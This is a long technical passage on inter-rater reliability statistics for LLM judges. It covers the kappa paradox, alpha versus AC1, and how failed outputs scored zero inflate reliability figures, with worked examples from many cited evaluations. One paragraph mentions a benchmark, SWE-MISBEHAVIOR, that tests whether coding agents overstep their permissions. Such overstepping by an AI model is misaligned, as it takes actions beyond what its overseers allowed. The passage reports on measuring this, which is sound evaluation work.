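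The same thing happens in real evaluations. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges answer yes-or-no questions about the safety of a chatbot's responses. One set contained 300 responses to requests for automated decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance. The researchers translated each response into five languages and checked whether a judge gave the same answer for all six versions. One question was whether the chatbot had refused the request, and for this set the answer was nearly always no.

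| Judge | Matching answers about refusal | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 100.00% | – |
| Command-A | 99.89% | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.89% | 0.00 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 99.88% | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.78% | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99.37% | 0.16 |

The dash for GPT-4o-Mini is the 0/0 case. With 300 responses in six languages, a single stray "yes" among the 1,800 answers would produce a match rate of 99.89 percent and an alpha of exactly 0. Gemini's answers matched across languages no more often than Command-A's did. Its alpha of 0.86 means its rare "yes" answers mostly fell on the same responses in different languages.

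### The kappa paradox

The kappa paradox is the combination of high observed agreement and low kappa. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described it in 1990. Shankar and Bangdiwala illustrate it with invented tables in which two raters classify 100 cases as yes or no.

| Both say yes | Both say no | Raters differ | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 45 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
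| 80 | 5 | 15 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | −0.05 | 0.89 |

The raters agree equally often in the first two rows, but kappa is less than half as large in the second because most cases there are rated yes. In the third row, the raters agree even more often, but kappa is negative.

The cause is the formula's denominator, 1 − Pe. When two categories are equally common, Pe is 0.5, and one disagreement in 100 cases lowers kappa by 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02. In the 98-of-100 example, 1 − Pe is only 0.0198, so each disagreement lowers kappa by about 0.01 / 0.0198, or roughly 0.5, and two disagreements lower it from 1 to about 0.

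Whether −0.01 is misleading depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The judges agreed on 98 reports, but each judge scored one report above 0 that the other scored 0. Knowing that one judge had given a report some credit would not help predict the other judge's score. Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested reporting agreement separately for each category, which shows both facts. In this example, agreement on zeros is 2 × 98 / (99 + 99), or about 0.99, and agreement on non-zero scores is 0.

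A second oddity is that, with the same raw agreement, kappa can be higher when one judge is much harsher than the other. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare two pairs of raters who both match on 60 of 100 cases. In one pair, the raters say yes to 60 and 70 cases, and kappa is 0.13. In the other, they say yes to 60 and 30, and kappa is 0.26. Hayes and Krippendorff prefer alpha partly for this reason. But alpha still has the first paradox, as the safety study shows. In English, the six judges matched on refusal in 99.77 percent of comparisons for the advice requests, with an alpha of 0.40. On a set of requests about violence and other overt harms, where refusals were common, they matched in only 95.47 percent, but alpha was 0.90.

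### Krippendorff and Gwet on what chance means

Krippendorff attributes the paradox to the data. If nearly every score is the same, he argues, there is almost no evidence of whether the judges can tell outputs apart, so a low or undefined coefficient is correct. He also proposed a measure of whether a set of scores contains enough information to test reliability. Moons and Vandervieren quote a similar view from the statistician Helena Kraemer and colleagues, who say it is well known that high reliability is very difficult to achieve in a very homogeneous population.

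Gwet objects to how kappa and alpha calculate chance agreement. Both use all the scores, as if each could have been a guess, which Gwet finds unacceptable because most scores are not guesses. For example, two judges who both give an empty file 0 have looked at it and found nothing there.

Feng and Zhao (2016) defend AC1 in *Do Not Force Agreement*, a reply to Krippendorff. For two categories, they explain Gwet's chance term as the probability that two guessing raters match, which is 1/2, multiplied by a proxy for how likely a rater is to guess. The proxy is the variance of the scores divided by the largest possible variance. In the 98-of-100 example, the chance term is 0.5 × (0.0099 / 0.25) = 0.0198, the same figure as before. This assumes that hard tasks produce both guessing and varied scores, while easy tasks produce neither.

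They add that alpha's chance term fell as the task became harder, in both a controlled experiment and a simulation, when it should have risen because people guess more when they are less sure. They also report that the paradox persists in data that meet Krippendorff's own criteria for sufficient information.

Gwet's side better explains why judges agree on empty files. They agree because the files are blank, and it would be odd to attribute that to chance. But uniform scores don't always mean that the task is easy. Raters can also produce them by giving the usual answer when they are unsure, and AC1 is calculated the same way in both cases.

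In *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017), for example, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials. One question was whether each trial had randomised individuals or whole communities. All three agreed on 84.2 percent of the trials, but kappa was 0.042, while AC1 was 0.881. The paper concludes that it might always be appropriate to use AC1.

The three evaluators chose "community" four, zero and six times. They agreed on 84.2 percent of the 57 trials, or 48, which left nine in dispute. Because the second evaluator never chose "community", all ten "community" labels fell on those nine trials, and the other two evaluators can have agreed on the label for only one of those trials. AC1 was therefore 0.881 even though the evaluators almost never agreed on which trials had randomised communities. Kappa's 95 percent confidence interval ran from −1 to 1, which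 fits Krippendorff's view that such data provide very little evidence either way.

The same evaluators also classified each trial's design, with a kappa of 0.230 and an AC1 of 0.781. Zec and colleagues write that the evaluators lacked the expertise to distinguish the less common designs from the usual one. If so, AC1 was fairly high partly because the evaluators had the same default answer, the usual design.

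Campagna, Lauri and colleagues (2024), in *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, had three readers check 59 scans for infected hip or knee replacements. On the first reading, the readers called five, four and four scans positive, and AC1 was 0.90, which the paper describes as excellent agreement. The AC1 formula gives this result only if the readers disagreed on eight scans and unanimously called at most one scan positive. The high AC1 therefore came mostly from agreement on negative scans, and offers little assurance that the readers would agree on a scan of an infected joint.

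Papers that compare coefficients often prefer the one that stays closest to percent agreement. Zec and colleagues call AC1's values plausible because they are consistent with the observed agreement, and Shankar and Bangdiwala credit B with the same property. But a coefficient that always stayed close to percent agreement would add little information to it. Feng and Zhao accept something like this for easy tasks. They find that percent agreement on those tasks correlates above 0.9 with AC1 and S, and conclude that percent agreement is better than its reputation.

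### Why neither answer extends to harder outputs

Two panels of judges could both give 0 to the same 100 empty files, even if the judges on the first panel would agree closely with each other about finished market reports and those on the second would score them at random.

Every coefficient in this section is calculated from the table of scores and the scale. The good panel and the bad panel have identical tables and the same scale, so the result is the same for both. Alpha is undefined, and AC1 is 1. An evaluator who sides with Gwet can say that the judges agreed on these files for a good reason, and one who sides with Krippendorff can say that the files did not test reliability, but neither can tell from the coefficients which panel they have.

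Hayes and Krippendorff require a reliability test to use a random, or nearly random, sample of the material in question, so unanimous zeros on failed outputs alone do not show that the judges are reliable on outputs in general.

A confidence interval does not solve the problem and can make it worse. Hayes and Krippendorff estimate the uncertainty of alpha by bootstrapping, drawing thousands of random samples from the data and recalculating alpha for each. Every sample from the all-zero set is also all zeros, so bootstrapping AC1 would give 1 each time and an interval from 1 to 1, which looks like complete certainty. In the 98-of-100 example, a random sample of 100 reports drawn with replacement has about a 13 percent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of missing both disputed reports. Kappa is 0/0 in those samples, and the software has to drop them or assign them a value.

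### Skewed scores in recent evaluations

Evaluators of language models now regularly meet these problems at both ends of the scale. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) wanted models to give equally good answers whatever race or gender a prompt mentions. Three LLM judges scored responses from 0 to 4 on criteria such as neutral tone. On prompts where race or gender should make no difference, all three gave the same score in 81.0 percent of cases, but weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, averaged only 0.260 between pairs of judges. On prompts where these details did matter, exact agreement was lower (72.4 percent) but kappa was higher (0.386).

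The paper correctly attributes the low kappas partly to most scores being near the top of the scale, which raises the agreement expected by chance. But the judges' disagreements were also large. All three scores matched exactly in 81.0 percent of cases and were within one point of each other in 85.3 percent. When the scores did not all match, the highest and lowest were therefore at least two points apart about three-quarters of the time, on a scale with only five possible scores. Demir and colleagues accept that individual scores are noisy and rely on medians and averages over many responses, which reduces random error but not any bias the judges share.

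Human markers produce the same pattern. In *Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026), pairs of university instructors graded students' reviews of each other's research proposals. For a group of two criteria called "additional points", weighted percent agreement was 0.98, alpha was −0.01 and Pearson's correlation was undefined. Alpha could still be calculated because it pools the raters' marks and needs only one to differ from the rest, whereas a correlation needs each rater's marks to vary.

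The researchers left the undefined correlation out of their average for all the review criteria, which was 0.18. Another convention would have given a different average, and an example from Moons and Vandervieren shows how much such a choice can matter. Four raters choose which of three categories apply to each of ten subjects. All four always select the first two categories, and they always split two against two on the third. The two unanimous categories add zero to the numerator and denominator of the coefficient that Moons and Vandervieren propose, and the result is −0.333. Their optional correction counts each unanimous category as full agreement and raises the result to 0.733, although the raters are still evenly split on the third category. Moons and Vandervieren note that researchers can apply the same correction to categories that nobody selects, which are equivalent to a criterion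 on which every output gets 0.

Rare problems pose a particular difficulty because they are often what the evaluator most wants to find. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents overstep their permissions and compares LLM judges' labels with human ones. Gemini-3-Flash reached a kappa of 0.85 on one type of violation but −0.01 and −0.02 on two others. After inspecting the judges' reasoning, the researchers attributed the negative values mainly to the rarity of those violations. This indicates that the judges were not guessing, but it does not show that they can catch a rare violation, because the few disagreements were on those cases.

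*From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal summaries, compared two sets of ratings of the summaries' form. The ratings matched exactly on 22 of 28 items (78.6 percent) and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11. Kappa was the same whether the researchers weighted disagreements linearly or by their squares, which suggests that the ratings used only two neighbouring marks. In that case, kappa could be negative only if the two sets never gave the less common mark to the same item. On legal language, where the ratings varied more, the two weighted kappas were 0.64 and 0.74.

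Norman and colleagues compared the verdicts of 21 LLM judges with the correct labels in three benchmarks and measured the gap between raw agreement and kappa for each judge. The average gap was 38.6 percentage points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. On MT-Bench, an exact match rate of 80 to 85 percent corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48.

A kappa of 0.48 on MT-Bench implies a chance rate of 62 to 71 percent, so one or two of the benchmark's three labels probably dominated. This does not quite fit their explanation of the gap, which describes the labels as balanced, with a one-in-three chance of a match. That chance rate would give a kappa of 0.70 to 0.78. By the kappa formula, the gap is Pe(1 − Po) / (1 − Pe), which shrinks as the judge makes fewer errors, although they say that its size depends on the benchmark and not on the judge. The smaller gap on RewardBench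 could be partly because the judges found it easier. The measurements still show that an evaluator cannot convert a match rate into a kappa without knowing how the labels were distributed.

Judges can also give uniform scores to outputs that differ in quality. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several language models scored the same attempted solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale, while two Qwen3 models, especially the larger one, scored most solutions close to 10. An evaluator with only the Qwen3 scores might have seen close agreement and concluded that nearly all the solutions were excellent. The GPT-OSS scores suggest that the solutions differed in quality and that the Qwen3 judges did not distinguish between them.

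## How do failed outputs change the reliability figure for a mixed set?

Most evaluations include both failed and finished outputs. An agent might write 90 market reports and crash on another 10, and the evaluator then calculates one reliability figure for all 100. Coefficients that are undefined when every score is zero return ordinary-looking values for this mixed set, so the evaluator gets no warning about the failures. But the unanimous zeros can raise those values a great deal, even if the judges score the finished reports inconsistently.

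### The formula for a mixed set

Suppose a share p of the outputs fail and every judge always gives them 0. The true scores of the completed outputs have mean M and variance T, and a single judge's score for a completed output has error variance E. Without failures, reliability is T / (T + E).

Failures add no error, because their scores never change from one judge to another. The average error variance over the whole set is therefore (1 − p)E. But failures do add variance in true scores. Differences among the completed outputs contribute (1 − p)T, and the gap of M points between the failures and the average completed output contributes p(1 − p)M², the usual formula for the variance between two groups. Reliability is the true-score variance divided by the total:

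reliability = [(1 − p)T + p(1 − p)M²] / [(1 − p)T + p(1 − p)M² + (1 − p)E]

Every term contains 1 − p, which cancels as long as p is below 1:

reliability = (T + pM²) / (T + pM² + E)

If completed reports have M = 6, T = 1 and E = 2, reliability with no failures is 1/3, or 0.33. If 10 percent of the outputs fail, pM² is 0.1 × 36 = 3.6, and reliability rises to 4.6 / 6.6, or 0.70. It more than doubles even though the judges are just as noisy on the completed reports.

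Failures also improve two simpler measures: how often two judges give the same mark, and the average standard deviation of one judge's scores when it marks each output several times. If two judges match on a share A of the completed outputs, they match on p + (1 − p)A of the mixed set. With whole-number marks and an error variance of 2, A is about 20 percent. If all the error is run-to-run noise, the standard deviation is √2, or 1.41, for a completed output and 0 for a failure, so the average is (1 − p) × 1.41.

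| Share of outputs that fail | Reliability | Exact agreement | Average run-to-run standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.33 | 20% | 1.41 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 28% | 1.27 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 60% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 0.94 | 92% | 0.14 |
| 100% | undefined | 100% | 0 |

A few failures change reliability much more than they change exact agreement or run-to-run spread. Those two measures change only in proportion to the number of failures, whereas reliability depends on the square of the distance between the failures' scores and the other scores. The effect is therefore larger when the completed reports score higher. If they averaged 3 instead of 6, a failure rate of 10 percent would raise reliability only to 0.49.

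A rise from 0.33 to 0.70 could change a decision about whether to use a judge. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* compares a judge's scores with human ones only if the judge meets the 0.7 guideline. Its reliability coefficient comes from a statistical model of each output's quality, so the numbers would differ. Even so, a few failures in the test set could help a noisy judge meet the guideline.

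At the other end of the table, reliability approaches 0.95 as the failure rate nears 100 percent, and is undefined only when every output has failed. Suppose 99 files are empty and two judges give the one finished report 4 and 8. The variance between the two judges' scores is 8 for that report and 0 for each empty file, which averages 0.08. The variance of the outputs' average scores is 0.36, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) doubles this to 0.72 because there are two judges. The ICC is therefore (0.72 − 0.08) / (0.72 + 0.08), or 0.80, even though the judges differed by four points on the only report they had to assess.

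### Good and bad judges become hard to tell apart

Failures also shrink the difference between a good panel's reliability figure and a bad one's. In the next example, both panels' scores for completed reports have a mean of 6 and a variance of 3. Nearly all the variance in the good panel's scores reflects real differences between reports (T = 2.9, E = 0.1). The bad panel's scores are random noise around 6 (T = 0, E = 3).

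| Share of outputs that fail | Reliability of the good panel | Reliability of the random panel |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.97 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

An evaluator who saw only the 0.86 figure would have no reason to suspect that the second panel cannot tell finished reports apart.

The same thing would happen to real judges. The formula can be rewritten as

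mixed reliability = 1 − (1 − r) / (1 + pd²)

where r is the reliability on completed outputs and d is their mean score divided by the standard deviation of their scores. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the ICC over 50 repeated trials was 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. Suppose an evaluator added enough empty files to make up 20 percent of the set, and that d was 3 for both judges. Their reliabilities would rise to 0.85 and 0.92, and the gap between them would shrink from 0.20 to 0.07.

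Correcting for chance does not remove the effect. Suppose two judges ignore the finished reports and pick whole-number marks from 4 to 8 at random. They match 20 percent of the time, as chance predicts, and Cohen's kappa is 0. If half the outputs are empty files that both judges score 0, the judges match on 60 percent of the whole set. The agreement expected by chance is 30 percent, because each judge now gives 0 half the time and each of the other five marks a tenth of the time. Kappa is (0.6 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or 0.43. If 90 percent of the outputs are empty files, kappa is 0.57.

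This is consistent with the kappa paradox. In the earlier example with 98 shared zeros and two disputed reports, kappa was −0.01. On the two disputed reports alone, kappa is −1 because the judges disagree on both. The 98 zeros therefore raised kappa by almost a full point, but it still looked low compared with the 98% agreement.

In all these examples, every judge gives the failures 0. If one judge instead gives a crashed run points for its long record of attempted steps, that run adds error, and the coefficient may fall.

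### Range restriction

Reliability falls when outputs are similar in quality. Psychologists call this range restriction, and Zhu traces the idea to Harold Gulliksen's 1950 textbook on mental tests. Adding failed outputs raises the reliability figure because it widens the range of quality.

Medical researchers meet both effects when they combine studies. Bobak, Barr and O'Malley (2018), in *Estimation of an inter-rater intra-class correlation coefficient that overcomes common assumption violations*, analysed scores for how far doctors involved patients in decisions. The same two raters had used the same instrument to score 311 recorded consultations from three groups of patients. The ICC was 0.82 in the first group, 0.30 in the second and 0.64 in the third. The second group's ICC was lower than the first's partly because of range restriction, since its consultations varied only about a quarter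 as much, and partly because the raters' error was larger.

Bobak and colleagues warn that an ICC for the combined data can make the instrument "look better in a meaningless way". This happens if doctors will use the instrument only to compare consultations within a similar group, because the combined ICC also reflects how well the instrument tells the groups apart.

Textbooks offer a correction for a change of range, but it does not work for a block of failures. It estimates the reliability in a narrower group as

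1 − (1 − R) × (variance in the wide group / variance in the narrow group)

where R is the reliability in the wide group. In the set with 50 percent failures, R is 0.905, the variance of all scores is 10.5 and the variance among completed reports is 3. The correction gives 0.67, twice the true value of 0.33. It assumes that judges make equally large errors on every output, whereas here they make none on half of them. Bobak and colleagues found a milder version of this in their data. The raters' scores varied most for consultations in the middle of the scale and least near its ends, so their model lets the error shrink towards both ends.

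### How much of a coefficient belongs to the judge

The checklist coefficient that Zhu tested is called KR-20:

KR-20 = K / (K − 1) × [1 − (sum of q(1 − q) over all items) / V]

K is the number of items, q is the share of answers that received credit for an item, and V is the variance of the answers' total scores. The formula does not separate the judge's errors from real differences between the answers.

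KR-20 was 0.52 for both Claude Haiku 4.5's marks and the correct ones, and Zhu attributes this near-tie partly to luck. The answers came from 15 science questions, each with a ten-item checklist. The model gave credit for 10.4 percent of the missing items and withheld it for 0.1 percent of those present. Independent errors at the same rates would have produced an average KR-20 of 0.470. The model's errors instead clustered in particular answers, which made some totals higher than others and pushed the coefficient back up. A judge's mistakes can therefore raise a reliability coefficient.

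The usable marks covered only 13 questions, and the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two coefficients ran from about −0.07 to +0.07. In the full simulation, Zhu varied the judge's error rate and the spread of the answers. A spread of 0 means that every answer had the same chance of containing each item. The 4.72 percent column matches the model's own error rate.

| Spread of the answers | KR-20, no errors | KR-20, 4.72% errors | KR-20, 10% errors | KR-20, 20% errors |
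|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

A judge with a 10 percent error rate and one with a 20 percent error rate could get almost the same reliability figure, 0.45 and 0.46, if the second judge scored a more varied set.

Zhu's data also allow a rough estimate of how much unreadable replies could have changed KR-20. The software could not extract ten clear verdicts from 30 of the model's 210 replies, and Zhu left those replies out. Some evaluation code would have recorded them as zeros. The other 180 totals had a mean of about 6 and a variance of about 4.5. Adding 30 totals of 0 would have raised the variance to about 8.3 and KR-20 from 0.52 to about 0.78, although none of those zeros would have been the model's own verdict.

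### Experiments with very bad outputs

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured the effect of adding bad outputs to a real test. GPT-5 scored responses to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four ordinary responses and one deliberately unhelpful one. Landesberg compared the judge's scores with reference scores supplied with the data.

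The judge's scores correlated 0.47 with the reference scores on the ordinary responses, and 0.82 when the unhelpful responses were included. The share of pairs that the judge put in the right order rose from 67.6 to 88.2 percent. The increase came from the pairs that included an unhelpful response, which the judge ordered correctly 98.2 percent of the time, and not from any improvement in comparing ordinary responses.

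Only four of the ten possible pairs for each prompt include the unhelpful response, but the percentages imply that these pairs made up about two-thirds of those counted. The measure leaves out ties, and the judge scored 66.5 percent of the pairs of ordinary responses as ties, so many of the hardest comparisons were not counted.

Unlike a block of failures, the unhelpful responses in this experiment had content, and Landesberg measured how well one judge matched a reference rather than how well several judges matched each other. But the cause is the same, since a group of outputs far below the rest adds a large difference that almost any judge will detect.

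Machine translation researchers ran into this problem before LLM judges existed. They test an automatic metric by correlating its scores for translation systems with human ratings. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, recalculated the correlations from a 2019 competition after removing systems that people had rated far above or below the rest. For English to German, 2 of the 22 systems were outliers.

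| Metric (English to German) | Correlation with all 22 systems | Correlation without the two outliers |
|---|---|---|
| ESIM | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| BLEU | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| YiSi-2 | 0.92 | −0.01 |

With the outliers included, YiSi-2 looked nearly as good as the other metrics, but its scores for the remaining 20 systems were unrelated to the human ratings. The outliers also hid most of the difference between BLEU and the two best metrics, much as failed outputs hide the difference between a good panel of judges and one that scores at random.

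Outliers can lower a correlation too. For Gujarati to English, YiSi-2's correlation was −0.57 with all 11 systems and 0.82 without the outlier. Mathur and colleagues explain that most metrics scored that system too highly. They advise against reporting only the correlation without outliers, because this would hide a real error. A judge that gives credit to an empty file makes the same kind of error, and an evaluator would want to know about it.

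### Pooling when nothing has failed

A combined figure can mislead even when every output is complete. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, examined human ratings of how well short summaries described computer code. Krippendorff's alpha for the three raters was 0.75 overall, but it was 1 for summaries on which all three agreed, 0.54 for those on which exactly two agreed, and 0.01 for those on which all three differed.

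He and colleagues warn that the separate figures can mislead, because sorting summaries by how much the raters disagreed guarantees low agreement in the most disputed group, even if some of the disagreement was random. On a different set with six raters, they avoided this by using three raters to sort the items and the other three to measure agreement. The same problem arises when an evaluator uses unanimous zeros to decide which outputs failed.

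In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) grouped outputs by the model that produced them, a grouping that does not depend on the judges' scores. They tested whether chatbots encourage users to become emotionally attached to them. A language model played the user in 800 conversations with eight chatbots. Two LLM judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored each reply from 0 to 3 on seven kinds of behaviour. A 0 was a good result, meaning the chatbot had kept an appropriate boundary.

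Across all 800 conversations, the rank correlation between the two judges' overall scores was 0.80. When the researchers calculated it separately for each chatbot, it averaged 0.47.

| Chatbot | Standard deviation of Claude Sonnet 4's scores | Rank correlation between the judges | Average difference between the judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
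| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Grok 3 Fast | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The judges agreed most about the chatbots whose scores varied most, and the correlation between spread and agreement was 0.95. Singh and colleagues attribute the low figures to range restriction rather than poor judging. They also point out that the judges' scores were closest together for a chatbot with a low rank correlation. This second argument is weak, because most of the difference between the judges came from GPT-5.2 giving higher scores throughout, so the gap between their scores is a poor measure of random error. Whatever the cause of the low figures, the judges did not agree on which of Claude Sonnet 4.6's conversations were worse.

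That mattered for the study's significance tests, which were meant to show whether a chatbot's scores rose when the simulated user pressed for a closer relationship. The tests compared those conversations with control conversations in which the same chatbot faced no such pressure.

The results depended heavily on how each judge used the lowest mark. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 0 to 52.4 percent of replies, while GPT-5.2 gave 0 to only 8.9 percent and 1 to most of the rest. In the control conversations, Claude Sonnet 4's scores averaged 0.29 and GPT-5.2's averaged 1.21. GPT-5.2's higher average left less room for scores to rise under pressure. The 24 main tests covered three kinds of pressure on each of the eight chatbots. Claude Sonnet 4's scores rose significantly in 22 of these tests and GPT-5.2's in 12. The two judges' scores led to different verdicts in 10 tests and showed effects in opposite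 directions in 7.

The rubric may be the cause. For three of the seven behaviours, judges had to score ordinary empathy towards a distressed user as 1 instead of 0. Singh and colleagues think that GPT-5.2 applied this rule to all seven, a shift that a rank correlation cannot detect.

### When the combined figure is the right one

The combined figure is appropriate if a company will use the scores only to decide which reports to discard and run again. For that purpose, leaving out failures would restrict the range artificially, because they are part of what an agent produces. The judges have to tell failures from successes, and the mixed set contains both in realistic proportions, so a reliability of 0.90 describes how well the scores do this. Even the random panel's 0.86 is valid here, because the panel almost never gives a finished report a mark close to 0.

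The combined figure can also suit comparisons between whole systems. Suppose one agent fails on 10 percent of its tasks and another on 40 percent, and the finished reports from each average 6. If failures count as 0, the agents average 5.4 and 3.6, and over many tasks the noise in individual scores has little effect on these averages. Landesberg accepts combined measures for comparing models across many prompts. In the study of emotional attachment, the two judges ranked the eight chatbots almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, despite their conflicting test results.

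But the figure does not apply to ranking completed outputs. If scores and errors follow bell curves, a reliability of 0.90 means that a single judge will rank two randomly chosen outputs correctly about 90 percent of the time. In the set with 50 percent failures, the reliability on completed outputs is still 0.33, so a judge will rank two of them correctly only about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

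*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a small test in which its author and an LLM judge each labelled parts of chatbot responses. It was easy for both to tell whether a question had been answered, but hard to tell a faithful answer from one that slightly overstated its source.

In Landesberg's results, when the judge had to choose the best response to each prompt from a group that included the unhelpful one, it achieved 67.2 percent of a perfect judge's improvement over random choice. When it chose among only the four ordinary responses, it achieved 21.0 percent. The first figure is relevant to a company whose system often produces useless responses, and the second to a company that has already filtered them out.

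## How stable are judges on outputs that did not fail?

An evaluator who infers reliability from unanimous zeros assumes that judges who agree at the bottom of the scale will also agree in the middle. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, had five LLM judges from different model families score conversations in which chatbots gave emotional support. The judges rated qualities such as whether the chatbot listened before it gave advice, on a scale from 1 to 10. They disagreed most about conversations with middling scores and least about those near either end.

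Huang and colleagues attribute the peak in disagreement at mid-range average scores to conversations whose quality is debatable. That is plausible, but the limits of the scale would also produce a peak, because scores that average near either end must be close together. Even judges who scored at random would therefore seem to agree most on the outputs with the highest and lowest averages. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator needs a measure of difficulty that does not come from the judges' scores.

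In the same study, one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each conversation twice. Over 2,565 cases, its run-to-run noise was 0.095, while the noise between judges was 1.439, about 15 times as large. The correlation between the two across cases was 0.05. If the judge repeated its scores mainly because the ends of the scale left no room to vary, both kinds of noise should be small on the same cases, since the same limit applies to both. But the judge repeated its scores about as well on cases that divided the panel as on cases that did not. Two runs give only a rough estimate of the noise in each case, which would weaken any correlation, but the fifteenfold gap does not depend on that estimate.

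So the floor alone does not explain run-to-run stability. A judge that gives an empty file 0 ten times may be just as consistent on a mediocre report, and still disagree with every other judge about the report's score. There is less evidence about poor outputs, because the leading chatbots in the study averaged between 8.0 and 9.6.

### Outputs that divide human raters

Human ratings provide an outside measure of difficulty. He et al. sorted outputs by how closely human raters agreed on them, then calculated Krippendorff's alpha between each LLM judge's scores and the median human score. One of their tests used commit messages, which are programmers' short descriptions of code changes. Six people had rated how well each message captured what changed. In the table, CodeVisionary and SE-Jury each combine several judgements from one model.

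| Judge | Humans unanimous (34 messages) | Humans within one point (186) | Humans further apart (180) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| CodeVisionary | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| SE-Jury | 0.69 | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| One human against the other five | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.34 |

The judges' performance on messages that the humans scored unanimously did not reliably predict their performance on the others. GPT-4 did best on the unanimous messages, but four of the other five judges beat it where the humans differed by a point. SE-Jury was 0.12 behind Claude Opus 4.8 on the unanimous messages and 0.44 behind on those with a one-point difference. An alpha of 0.87 requires scores that vary from message to message, so the unanimous messages were a harder test than a batch of empty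 files. There were only 34 unanimous messages, though, so the order of the judges in the first column is uncertain.

Agreement falls from left to right partly because the human panel's median becomes a less reliable standard. A single human rater's agreement with the other five dropped from 1.00 to 0.34, nearly as far as GPT-4's agreement with the panel. When people disagree about a message, a judge can give it a reasonable score that still differs from their median.

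Agreement does not always fall much as outputs become more disputed. GPT-4-turbo's alpha for the content of Java code summaries was 0.63 where three raters were unanimous, 0.51 where two matched and 0.45 where all three differed, although the last group had only 23 summaries. On a second question about the commit messages, how well they explained why the change was made, GPT-4's alpha for the same three levels of agreement was 0.58, 0.76 and 0.63. Claude Opus 4.8's alpha was −0.03 on the unanimous messages and 0.56 on the most disputed ones. He and colleagues attribute the low values on unanimous messages to skewed scores, which also cause the kappa paradox. A coefficient can therefore be lowest on the easiest outputs, so an evaluator who compares groups needs to check how much the scores vary within each one.

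### One judge, many runs

*The Coin Flip Judge?* has the most detailed data on how a judge's verdicts vary when it repeats the same judgment. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored answers one at a time, and for each of 29 questions, each model also compared two answers 50 times. The flip rate is the share of those 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
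| Average flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Questions with no flips | 8 of 29 | 10 of 29 |
| Questions with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |

None of these answers failed, and both sets averaged above 9 out of 10, so a judge can be perfectly consistent on good work. Few of the questions have a flip rate near the 14 percent average. *The Coin Flip Judge?* defines easy questions as those with a flip rate below 10 percent. Flip rates average 2.9 percent on the easy questions and 23.6 percent on the hard ones, but the definition guarantees a gap between the groups, just as selecting outputs that every judge scored 0 guarantees agreement.

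The subject of the question is a more independent guide to a judge's stability. Both judges had flip rates below 5 percent on knowledge and role-play questions, but 39 and 22 percent on coding questions. On ethics questions, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict and GPT-4.1-mini changed it 27 percent of the time. Each subject had only two to four questions, and the differences between subjects were not statistically significant.

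Range restriction probably lowered the judges' intraclass correlations for single scores, which were 0.58 and 0.77. Nearly all the answers were strong, so the variance between questions was only about 0.44, while the run-to-run variance was 0.359 (a standard deviation of about 0.6 points). If the variance between questions had been 4, the same noise would have given a reliability of 4 / 4.359, or 0.92. The real figure for such a set could be lower, because scores near 5 have more room to vary between runs than scores near 9.

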